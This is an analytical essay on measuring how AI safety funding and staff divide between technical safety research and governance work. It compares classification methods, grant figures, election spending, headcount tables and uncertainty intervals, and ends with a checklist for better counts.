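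Three real grants show how much the method matters:

- **Research:** Founders Pledge's $500,000 for FAR.AI's manipulation tests.
- **General support:** $4.13 million for Epoch AI in 2025, from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called.
- **Fellowship:** about $2.34 million for ERA in 2025, also from Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *ERA* describes it as support for two research fellowship programmes on risks from advanced AI and a conference on technical AI governance.

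| Method | FAR.AI | Epoch AI | ERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder's programme | No answer | No answer | Field-building |
| Recipient | Technical | 20% technical, 80% governance | Field-building |
| Stated purpose | Governance | No answer | Unclear |
| Keywords | Technical ("evaluations") | No answer | Governance ("technical AI governance") |

No method classifies all three grants as either technical or governance work. The programme names for FAR.AI and Epoch, "Global Catastrophic Risks" and "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", cover both kinds of work. Epoch's 20% comes from McAleese's staff figures and assumes that everyone costs the same. A keyword search would count ERA's whole grant as governance because of one conference, which probably accounted for a small part of the money.

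An estimator could combine the methods by classifying grants by their stated purpose where there is one, classifying general support by the recipient's staff, and listing the fellowships separately until ERA says what its fellows worked on. That gives $0.83 million for technical work and $3.81 million for governance, a technical share of 18%. Classifying the FAR.AI grant by recipient instead raises the share to 29%.

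### The split for 2023

The 2026 history of the field is one of the few sources with figures for both technical and governance work. It puts 2023 funding at $24.6 million for technical safety, or 57% of the combined total, and $18.4 million for governance. Governance funding had been only $0.4 million in 2018 and $3.6 million in 2021.

These figures may cover only one donor, not the whole field. They add up to $43 million, which is close to the $46 million or so that Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety that year and far below the roughly $80 million that McAleese's overview implies for all the funders it covers.

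They also seem to leave out Open Philanthropy's five-year grant to CSET, worth $11 million a year. The history's governance figure for 2021 is only $3.6 million, so it can't include an instalment of that size, and the 2023 figure probably doesn't either. Adding $11 million to 2023 raises governance to $29.4 million and lowers the technical share to 46%, so governance would have received more than technical work. A fair comparison would also spread the technical grants over their real length.

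### What to do with field-building

Field-building is the largest category in the history, at $326.1 million over all years, or 48% of the $680 million the history assigns to any line of work. It includes funds and fellowships but also large government programmes. If all $159 million listed for the UK AI Security Institute is in this category, the institute accounts for almost half of it, though most people would say the institute tests models and advises ministers. Without that money, the category would total about $167 million.

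The history gives no field-building figure for 2023. If field-building had the same 48% share that year as it has overall, it came to about $40 million. The table adds this assumed amount to the $24.6 million and $18.4 million for the other two categories.

| Treatment of field-building | Technical | Governance | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | $24.6 million | $18.4 million | 57% |
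| Divided in proportion | $47.5 million | $35.5 million | 57% |
| Divided equally | $44.6 million | $38.4 million | 54% |
| All technical | $64.6 million | $18.4 million | 78% |
| All governance | $24.6 million | $58.4 million | 30% |

If field-building is kept as a third category, technical work also gets 30% of the money, but governance gets 22%, not 70%. Someone who reads only "30% technical" could easily assume that the rest went to policy.

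Dividing field-building money in proportion assumes that training programmes serve technical and governance work in the same ratio as the other grants. The grant descriptions often allow a more accurate division. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* lists a grant of about $1.04 million for ARENA, a programme that prepares people for technical alignment jobs. That money belongs on the technical side, and the $441,613 that Open Philanthropy gave GovAI for "AI governance field-building" belongs on the governance side. Only grants that serve both fields, such as the $6.65 million for FAR.AI's events, then need a rule for dividing them.

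Programme names don't reliably identify field-building grants. Open Philanthropy filed ARENA under capacity building, its term for much of field-building, but lists the GovAI grant under AI risk. According to Longterm Wiki, GovAI also intended to use part of that money for research, so even a grant with "field-building" in its title may fund other work.

### Why subtraction fails for Coefficient Giving

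Coefficient Giving is the largest funder, so its own split would go a long way towards settling the field's. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says that it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025. Its public database lists $324.3 million for the whole of its main AI fund that year, including governance. It is tempting to subtract the first from the second and call the remainder governance:

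$324.3 million − $351 million = −$26.7 million

Governance spending can't be negative, so the two figures must cover different grants. Besides the GCR Opportunities Fund and unpublished grants, dates may explain some of the difference, since the database may list a grant under a different year from the year Coefficient Giving committed the money.

Subtracting the $351 million in technical commitments from the two funds' combined $409.3 million leaves a more believable $58.3 million, but that isn't a governance figure either. If $40 million of the second fund's grants had nothing to do with AI, public governance grants would total $18.3 million. If all of that fund's grants concerned AI but $30 million of the technical commitments were missing from the database, public governance grants would total $88.3 million. Unpublished governance grants would add to either total.

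The September post gives totals for biosecurity ($30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026) but not for governance. It mentions that Caleb Watney has joined to lead AI policy work in Washington, but not how much the policy team spends. It also says that Coefficient Giving is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. From the wording, this seems to cover the same three areas as the $351 million, whereas Manifund describes the $1 billion as an allocation to all catastrophic risks. Estimating governance funding by subtraction would be no more reliable for 2026 than for 2025.

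The $351 million includes more than technical safety as most estimators would define it. For 2024 the equivalent figure was $168 million, while Open Philanthropy put its spending on technical safety alone at about $50 million. If the two figures are comparable, the other $118 million or so, about 70%, went to security and field-building. This estimate also relies on subtracting figures from different places, so it deserves some caution. But it suggests that labeling the whole $351 million "technical" could overstate technical safety spending by more than a factor of two.

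A governance total from Coefficient Giving would have the opposite problem, because it would probably include a lot of engineering. *Request for Proposals*, a notice of its call for AI governance projects, lists technical AI governance alongside policy, law and international coordination. According to the grants directory Granted AI, the call covers model evaluations and standards. An evaluations group could therefore be classed as technical in McAleese's table but as governance in its funder's accounts.

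### Sorting one page of grants by hand

Instead of subtracting, one can read the grants and add up the technical and governance money separately. One page of Open Philanthropy's old list, apparently from around early 2025, has 24 grants with stated amounts, totaling $27.92 million. All but one are under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so the funder's label doesn't separate technical from governance work.

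Going by titles and recipients, the grants fall into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Oxford AI Governance Initiative, GovAI, Global Shield | $13.17 million |
| Technical safety | Timaeus, University of Texas, a Berkeley robotics and AI lab | $3.28 million |
| Training and other field-building | MATS, an EU technology policy fellowship | $2.32 million |
| Measurement, forecasting and audits | Epoch AI, MIT research on AI trends, AI benchmarks | $9.15 million |

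The last group is the hardest to classify as technical or governance work. It includes $615,000 for cryptographic proofs that would make audits of AI systems more secure. Building the proofs is technical work, but the purpose of audits is to hold developers to rules.

Excluding field-building, the technical share is 49% if the last group counts as technical and 13% if it counts as governance. Two people could get these different shares while agreeing on the amounts and on what the recipients do.

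A single page of grants doesn't represent the whole year, though. Coefficient Giving made the $28.7 million grant to FAR.AI in September 2025, and that grant is larger than all the grants on the page combined. Including it raises the technical share from 13–49% to 59–76%. Anyone estimating the year's split should therefore start with the largest grants and check the small ones only if there is time.

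### How other funders divide their money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) doesn't publish a split, but an outsider has sorted its 2025 recommendations by cause, using the websites of 89 organisations. The minimum for AI was $28.2 million, which counts only groups that clearly did mainly AI work. The maximum was $30.6 million, which adds groups that did some, and the midpoint was $29.4 million. This method is sensible for separating AI from biosecurity, because few groups do both, but it works less well for separating technical from governance work within AI. On the Open Philanthropy page above, it gives a midpoint of 31% technical, but the minimum and maximum are so far apart that the midpoint means little.

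SFF divided its main round for 2026 into tracks. The Freedom Track recommended $31.2 million, the Main Track $13.5 million and the Fairness Track $8.0 million, and SFF attributes another $10.4 million to a "Synthetic Mean Recommender". The tracks don't separate technical work from governance work. A laboratory or a campaign group could fit any of them, and Jaan Tallinn's priorities include both liability laws and hardware-level controls on AI.

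The other large funders offer only hints:

- Longview's only published figure for its Frontier AI Fund is that the fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months.
- Macroscopic's only named AI programme is AI governance, but its interests include cooperation between advanced AI systems, which can be highly technical.
- Astralis supports international cooperation and safety capacity in Asia and governance capacity in Europe. Its named grantees include the Institute for Law & AI's EU team, so its money looks mostly like governance.
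- Schmidt Sciences funds academic research on AI safety, most of it presumably technical.

Even if all of Astralis's expected $100 million for 2026 is for governance and all of Schmidt's $20 million is for technical work, the other $364 million, from SFF, Longview and Macroscopic, has no published division. That is three quarters of the five funders' total, so the technical share could be anything from 4% to 79%. Neither extreme is plausible, but ruling them out requires knowledge of individual grants.

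Founders Pledge is smaller and more open. It lists five AI grants for the first half of 2026, totalling about $1.16 million. Three, worth $763,000, are listed under AI evaluation, and two, worth $401,600, under coordinating AI governance. Judging by these headings, 66% of the money is technical. But Founders Pledge says the evaluation grants are meant to help regulators who have the authority to test models and not the means, so all five grants count as governance if classified by purpose.

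The governance total also depends on which donors an estimator looks up. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports funding for work on how AI affects democratic institutions, workers' rights, journalism and education. Humanity AI, a joint fund of several foundations, isn't in Manifund's table of AI safety funders. The grants in this one announcement add up to about as much as the history's governance figure for all of 2023. They belong in the count if governance is defined broadly, but most of them probably don't if it is limited to catastrophic risks.

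### The $160 million grant to Resolution

The $160 million grant for Resolution in 2026 was large enough to shift that year's split between technical and governance work by itself. It equals 46% of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025.

There is little doubt that Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution belongs on the technical side. Resolution does theoretical and experimental research on alignment, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive called the money a technical safety grant, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The amount is less certain, because only $108 million is the base and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing the group needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The base also includes a small budget for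 regranting, which Resolution plans to use for outside alignment research and shared infrastructure for the field. Adding those grants to the $160 million would count them twice.

If the rest of the field gets $500 million in a year, divided equally between technical and governance work, adding the full grant raises the technical share from 50% to 62%, and adding only the base raises it to 59%. If the full grant pays for four years of work and the estimator counts a quarter of it, the share is 54%. The four years are a guess, because Resolution's announcement doesn't say how long the money should last.

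Other large grants in 2026 are also hard to assign to a single year. Redwood Research's grant of $70 million or more covers two years and is clearly for technical work. Epoch AI's new grant is $68 million over three years, and it is again unclear how to divide it between technical and governance work. Splitting it by McAleese's staff figures would put $54 million under governance, but those figures date from 2025, and Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity and adding programmes on the economics of AI.

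Counting donated computing would raise technical work's share further, because policy research needs very little computing. In October 2026 Nvidia promised computing that it values at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Manifund leaves this out of its table. At Nvidia's valuation, including it would add $50 million a year to the technical side.

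### Lobbying and elections

Lobbying means trying to persuade officials to support or oppose particular measures. When a nonprofit lobbies, the cost is mostly salaries, which are usually already in its budget or in grants to it. Open Philanthropy's page lists $2.32 million for Global Shield and $580,236 for Good Ancestors, both for advocacy on global catastrophic risks. It makes sense to count the AI part of such grants as governance. Adding the amounts these groups report in lobbying disclosures would count the salaries twice.

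Election spending is harder to classify. In the United States much of it goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts to support or oppose candidates but can't give money to the candidates' campaigns. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, drew on filings with the Federal Election Commission and other reports for these figures, which date from 16 October, before the midterm elections:

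| Group | Aim | Amount | What the amount is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Discourage AI regulation | $28.4 million | Spending to date |
| Tomorrow Together | AI safety | $4 million | Announced spending |
| Public First | AI safety | $3 million | One gift to another super PAC |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI safety | $1.2 million | Spending against candidates whom Leading the Future supports |

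The three safety groups' amounts add up to $8.2 million, which is also what Leading the Future spent opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores. Hashim and Irwin describe Public First's $3 million as "another" gift, so there were earlier ones, and the safety groups' total for the election is higher.

The best reason to count this money is that it has the same purpose as much other governance work. A donor who wants stricter rules for AI can pay a think tank to draft a bill or pay for advertisements that help elect someone who will vote for it. Leaving out the advertisements makes governance spending look smaller than it is and hides any movement of money between the two.

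But a candidate, if elected, would vote on many issues besides AI, and an advertisement for one may not mention AI. Public First gave $3 million to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener, a longtime advocate of AI safety whose election would also affect many other policies. Including election money would also make governance spending seem to shrink in every year without a national election. And some of the money comes from companies with a commercial interest in the rules, such as Anthropic, which backs Public First.

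The total also depends on whose spending is counted. Leading the Future's work is governance by the usual definition, so a literal count would include its $28.4 million, more than three times the $8.2 million. A count of safety funding would exclude it, as Green-Lowe excluded lobbyists who wanted no regulation. Either count is defensible as long as the estimator doesn't include only one side's political money and call the result the total spent on AI governance.

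None of this changes the 2026 split much. If the $1.85 billion implied by Manifund's table were 60% technical, adding the $8.2 million to governance would lower the technical share to 59.7%, and adding Leading the Future's spending as well would lower it to 58.8%. Election spending matters more for comparing advocacy groups' budgets. The simplest solution is to count nonprofit lobbying as governance and list election spending on its own line, with separate figures for each side of the debate.

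### Policy grants that funders don't disclose

Super PACs have to name their donors, but many other channels for policy money are less open. American law limits how much a charity can lobby and forbids it to support candidates, so some groups set up a separate organisation for political work, which generally doesn't have to name its donors publicly. Wealthy individuals don't have to publish what they give either.

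Funders and recipients also have reasons not to disclose the funding even when it goes to an ordinary think tank. A think tank that hopes to persuade legislators may not want its opponents to call it a billionaire's project. Coefficient Giving is evidently aware of this kind of suspicion, since its reason for giving away its shares in AI companies is to keep anyone from saying that its policy grants protect its investments.

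Some money is missing from a funder's records because another donor made the grant. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* says that Coefficient Giving's main donor, Good Ventures, is not well placed to support some areas and organisations, and that Coefficient Giving recommends opportunities to outside donors. If those opportunities include grants to policy groups, Coefficient Giving's staff may have chosen the grants, but its database won't include the payments.

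Technical grants are missing from the database too, including those to Resolution and Redwood. But a laboratory that has just received $160 million wants researchers to know that it is hiring, so an estimator can find the amount in its announcement. Policy groups have less reason to announce grants, and some have reason not to. Adding only publicly announced grants to the database will therefore tend to make the field look more technical than it is.

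Outsiders cannot know how much policy funding is missing from the estimates. In the history's figures for 2023, technical safety received $6.2 million more than governance. Two or three undisclosed governance grants the size of GovAI's $3 million grant in February 2025 would eliminate that difference.

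## Testing how far the split depends on the counting rules

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, as first published, lists 620 technical and 489 non-technical FTEs for 2025, so 56% of the total is technical, a lead of 131. Reversing that lead would require removing 132 technical FTEs but reclassifying only 66 as non-technical, because each reclassified FTE lowers one total and raises the other. The rules for classifying people can therefore affect the split more than the rules for including them.

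### One rule at a time

Each row of this table changes one of McAleese's rules and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 620 | 489 | 56% |
| Correct the duplicate row for Apart Research | 604 | 489 | 55% |
| Drop MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for Safe AI as field-building | 572 | 489 | 54% |
| Count METR and Apollo as governance | 570 | 539 | 51% |
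| Count METR, Apollo and the UK institute's technical staff as governance | 520 | 589 | 47% |
| Leave out the British, European and American government institutes | 570 | 404 | 59% |
| Divide European and American institute staff two to one, like the British | 660 | 449 | 60% |
| Replace the rows for Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI with the 2026 company tally, all technical | 908 | 469 | 66% |

The only one of these changes that reverses the technical majority is reclassifying 100 model testers from technical safety to governance because their results inform decisions about AI. Moving only METR and Apollo, or only the UK institute, leaves a narrow technical majority.

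Errors in single rows matter much less. One reader of McAleese's post thought that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. Adding ten technical FTEs raises the share by less than half a percentage point. (The duplicate row costs only 16 FTEs, not 20, because the published total was already 4 too low.)

The last row of the table is the least certain. It uses Olson's rough count of 373 safety staff at four companies, which doesn't separate technical staff from policy staff. About 220 of them, or 59%, would have to work on governance to eliminate the technical majority. That seems unlikely at companies that employ many researchers and engineers, though a broad definition of safety could include many people who do neither technical nor governance work. The count may also soon be out of date, since Mentat mentions a report from three days after Olson's column that OpenAI planned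 to nearly double its staff in 2026.

Some of the changes offset each other. Moving the model testers and using the company tally together gives 808 technical and 569 non-technical FTEs, a technical share of 59%. Moving the testers, dropping the three field-building groups and correcting the duplicate gives a technical share of 44%. An estimator who wanted a technical or a non-technical majority could therefore get it using defensible rules.

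Counting trainees could change the split more than anything in the table. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety fellowships in 2026. If each fellowship takes three months of full-time work, that is 500 to 625 FTEs. Adding 500 to the original totals gives a technical share of 70% if all the fellows do technical work and 39% if they all do governance. The real division is somewhere in between, but the estimator has to know it before including the fellows.

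The people McAleese's search missed would change the split only if he missed a larger proportion of one group than of the other. Adding 50% to both lists leaves the technical share at 56%, while adding 50% to only the technical list raises it to 66%. University researchers are a reason to expect that the technical list should be longer, and Green-Lowe's count of American governance staff is a reason to expect the same of the governance list.

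### An interval for the technical share

The table treats each staff number as exact. Hilton's 2022 figures from AI Watch have ranges, which makes it possible to calculate an interval for the share as well. The 90% intervals are 76 to 536 technical FTEs and 51 to 359 governance FTEs. If both are lognormal and their errors are independent, the calculation has four steps:

1. **Find the middle of each interval.** This is the geometric mean of its ends, about 202 for technical work and 135 for governance. Their ratio is 1.49.
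2. **Find how far the ends are from the middle.** Both intervals run from the middle divided by about 2.66 to the middle multiplied by 2.66. The natural logarithm of 2.66 is 0.98.
3. **Combine the two spreads.** The square root of 0.98² + 0.98² is 1.38, which corresponds to a factor of about 4. The interval for the ratio therefore runs from 1.49 ÷ 4 to 1.49 × 4, or from about 0.4 to 6.
4. **Turn the ratio into a share.** A ratio of R technical people for each governance person gives a technical share of R ÷ (1 + R). With unrounded figures, the interval for the share is 27% to 86%, with a middle of 60%.

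On these assumptions, there is about a two-in-three chance that most of the people did technical work, so AI Watch's data could not establish which side was larger.

The errors in the two counts probably aren't independent, though. If Hilton defined work on existential risk too broadly, both counts are too high, and if the database included many former employees, it probably included them in both fields. Errors like these mostly cancel when one count is divided by the other. Classification errors distort the ratio more, because counting a governance worker as technical makes the technical count too high and the governance count too low.

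The next table shows how the interval changes with the correlation between the two errors, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the correlation were 1, both numbers would always be too high or too low by the same factor.

| Correlation | Technical people per governance person | Technical share |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.27 to 8.1 | 22% to 89% |
| 0 | 0.38 to 5.9 | 27% to 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.56 to 4.0 | 36% to 80% |
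| 0.9 | 0.96 to 2.3 | 49% to 70% |

A moderate positive correlation between the errors in the two estimates seems most plausible, since one person made both from one database. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the interval for the split just includes a governance majority. A positive correlation also makes the total less certain, because errors in the same direction add up. An estimator can therefore know the split fairly well but the size of the field poorly, or the reverse.

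Hilton's final figure of three quarters drew on two more sources. If we use the wider combined range for each side, which allows for errors that the three sources share, and treat the two sides as independent, the technical share ranges from 40% to 91%, with a central estimate of 72%. McAleese's 56% for 2025 is well inside that range, so the difference between the two published shares is weak evidence of any change in the field.

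### Whether governance's share rose after 2022

McAleese's own lists are a better basis for comparison than two estimates by different people, but they can support several answers. One reader concluded from the post that governance had been growing more slowly than technical safety, even in the last three years. But if every organisation's staff stayed constant, the lists imply that the non-technical side grew slightly faster in those years, at about 18% a year compared with about 16% on the technical side.

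The next table gives the non-technical share in both years under six methods. Each method uses the corrected 2025 figure of 604 technical FTEs or rows counted in it.

| Method | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the two lists as McAleese counted them | 24% | 45% |
| Use only the 31 organisations named in 2022 | 28% | 44% |
| The same 31, with three rows corrected for 2025 | 28% | 36% |
| Add older organisations that the 2022 list left out | 38% | 45% |
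| Project the 2025 list back with constant staff | 43% | 45% |
| Project the 2025 list back with steady growth | 50% | 45% |

The first method mixes real growth with the effects of a longer list of organisations and a wider definition. Counting only the 31 organisations on both lists removes the effect of the longer list. They had 197 technical and 76 non-technical FTEs in 2022, and 228 and 176 in 2025, so about three quarters of their growth was in non-technical work.

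But some of that growth comes from counting staff more broadly in individual rows. GovAI's rise from 10 FTEs to 40, for example, is partly due to counting its whole staff. Counting only its 17 researchers, and using the figures that staff at the Leverhulme Centre and CHAI suggested for their own organisations (about 6 and 18), cuts the overall growth from 16 percentage points to 8.

The fourth method keeps McAleese's original 2022 numbers for the organisations he named then and adds organisations he found later but dates to 2022 or before. It uses 2025 staff numbers for the added organisations because no earlier ones exist, and these are probably too large for 2022. It also drops the 2022 catch-all rows, because many of the people in them may belong to the added organisations.

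Both projections depend on a guess about past staff numbers. Replacing McAleese's constant staff numbers with steady growth from one person turns a small rise in the non-technical share into a fall. Assuming growth reduces the estimate of past technical staff more, because technical groups on the list tend to be younger. It also gives the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and Conjecture one technical person each in 2022, when McAleese had counted ten at each, so the 50% figure isn't credible. Projecting from a single year's list can't settle whether the non-technical share rose or fell.

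New organisations provide some evidence that doesn't depend on old staff numbers. Those that McAleese dates to 2023 or later have 243 technical and 195 non-technical FTEs, so 45% are non-technical. If the field was about a quarter non-technical in 2022, the new organisations raised that share a lot, but if it was already 43%, they hardly changed it. The British, European and American government institutes, which certainly didn't exist in 2022, account for 85 of the 195 non-technical FTEs.

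The answer also depends on whether the model testers count as governance, because all 100 of them are in rows dated 2023. If they do, two thirds of the new positions are in governance. Governance's share in the projection with constant staff then rises from 43% to 54%, rather than to 45%.

A rise of 5 to 10 percentage points seems more likely than the 20 or so implied by the published totals. A like-for-like test would apply one definition to both years. It would use archived staff pages to count the same organisations in 2022 and 2025, then add those that opened in between and subtract those that closed. The search for organisations active in 2022 would have to be as thorough as the search for those active in 2025, which is difficult because groups that failed early leave few traces.

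### Why the shares of people and money differ

If p is the technical share of people, and a technical person costs r times as much as a governance person, the technical share of the money is:

rp ÷ (rp + 1 − p)

If technical work has 56% of the people, which is McAleese's figure, it gets 72% of the money when a technical person costs twice as much as a governance person, and 79% when the cost is three times as much. Company salaries and computing can easily make the difference that large. But a technical person can also cost less than a governance person, for example if the technical people are mostly doctoral students and the governance people are experienced lobbyists in Washington. If a technical person costs half as much, technical work's share of the money falls to 39%.

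Grants cover only part of this spending because companies pay for their own safety researchers. Suppose that funders give $500 million in a year, split equally between technical and governance work. Adding $373 million for company safety teams ($1 million for each person in Olson's tally) and $80 million for the UK institute, with the institute's money also split equally, raises the technical share from 50% to 70%.

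For the same reason, dividing total grants by total headcount doesn't give the cost of a person. Manifund's $566 million for 2025, divided by McAleese's original 1,109 FTEs, is about $510,000 per FTE. Leaving out his 240 FTEs at the three large companies and the government institutes, which mostly aren't funded by grants, raises the figure to $651,000. If the field has 3,000 people, which is consistent with 80,000 Hours' guess of a few thousand, the figure is $189,000. These results differ because the headcounts differ, not because of any difference in pay or computing costs.

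Dividing funding by staff separately for each side can give a reassuring but meaningless result. The 2026 history of the field records $24.6 million for technical safety in 2023 and $18.4 million for governance. McAleese's constant-staff model gives 522 technical and 382 non-technical FTEs for that year. That works out to about $47,000 and $48,000 a person, which could suggest that both kinds of work cost the same. Neither amount would cover the salary and overheads of a typical researcher at a safety organisation. The funding figures probably cover money from one main donor, while the staff figures cover people across the whole field.

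Comparing costs requires spending and staff figures from the same organisations over the same period. Annual accounts from ten technical and ten governance nonprofits, with average staff numbers for the year, would give a better value for r than dividing field-wide totals, though that value would cover only nonprofits.

### A checklist for a better count

Researchers who measure other workforces face similar problems. CSET, the Georgetown policy institute, wanted to count the people who develop AI systems in the United States. Earlier counts had combined them with people who use AI tools in other jobs and people whose tasks AI might change. CSET's narrower definition included only jobs that require specialised knowledge, skills and abilities and contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems.

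CSET then built a machine learning classifier to apply this definition and ran it on American job postings from January 2010 to February 2026. The classifier identified about 1.6 million postings for AI development, including 331,445 in 2025. From a separate set of employee profiles, CSET estimated that about 519,000 people did this work in March 2026, less than 1% of American employment and far fewer than earlier counts had found. The proportion of jobs that directly support AI development varied widely even among highly technical occupations, so counting by occupation alone would have been unreliable.

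An estimator could do the same for AI safety by defining technical safety, technical governance and other governance work, labelling a few hundred job postings by hand and training a classifier on them. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* already includes some of the data, in a daily archive of job postings from Anthropic and OpenAI. But Epoch AI points out that a team with 20 open roles may be large and growing or may have just started.

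Safety work is also so rare that even a good classifier could greatly overcount the people doing it. Suppose 1,000 of CSET's 519,000 workers do technical safety, and a classifier finds all of them but also wrongly selects 1% of the rest. It would report about 6,200 people, more than four fifths of them by mistake. Someone would have to check the selected profiles by hand, or limit the search to employers known to do some safety work.

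A better count of the field would therefore include the following:

1. **Public rows.** Each row gives the employer, the number of people, the share of their time that qualifies, the source and the date. If some organisations don't want to be named, an outside checker can see their rows and confirm the total.
2. **Written inclusion rules.** The estimator writes them before counting and says how they apply to difficult cases, such as model testers, trainees, company security staff and officials who regulate ordinary software. A list of organisations that the estimator considered and rejected is almost as useful as the list of those included.
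3. **Two independent coders.** Both classify the same people or organisations without seeing each other's answers, and the estimator reports how often they agree. If they agree on 80 people out of 100 and each calls 60 of them technical, chance alone would produce agreement on 52. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for this, is (80 − 52) ÷ (100 − 52), or 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Large organisations need a separate check, since a disagreement about the UK institute moves more people than disagreements about a dozen small groups.
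4. **A mixed category.** Technical governance gets its own column, as do trainees and support staff. Readers who prefer two columns can then combine the figures by their own rule.
5. **Ranges for the rows and the split.** The estimator gives an interval for each staff number and says which errors are likely to affect many rows together. The interval for the technical share needs its own calculation, because an interval for the total doesn't provide one.
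6. **A recount of earlier years.** Whenever the rules or the list change, the estimator applies the new version to at least one earlier date and keeps the old version public. Without that recount, readers will mistake some of the changes in method for growth.
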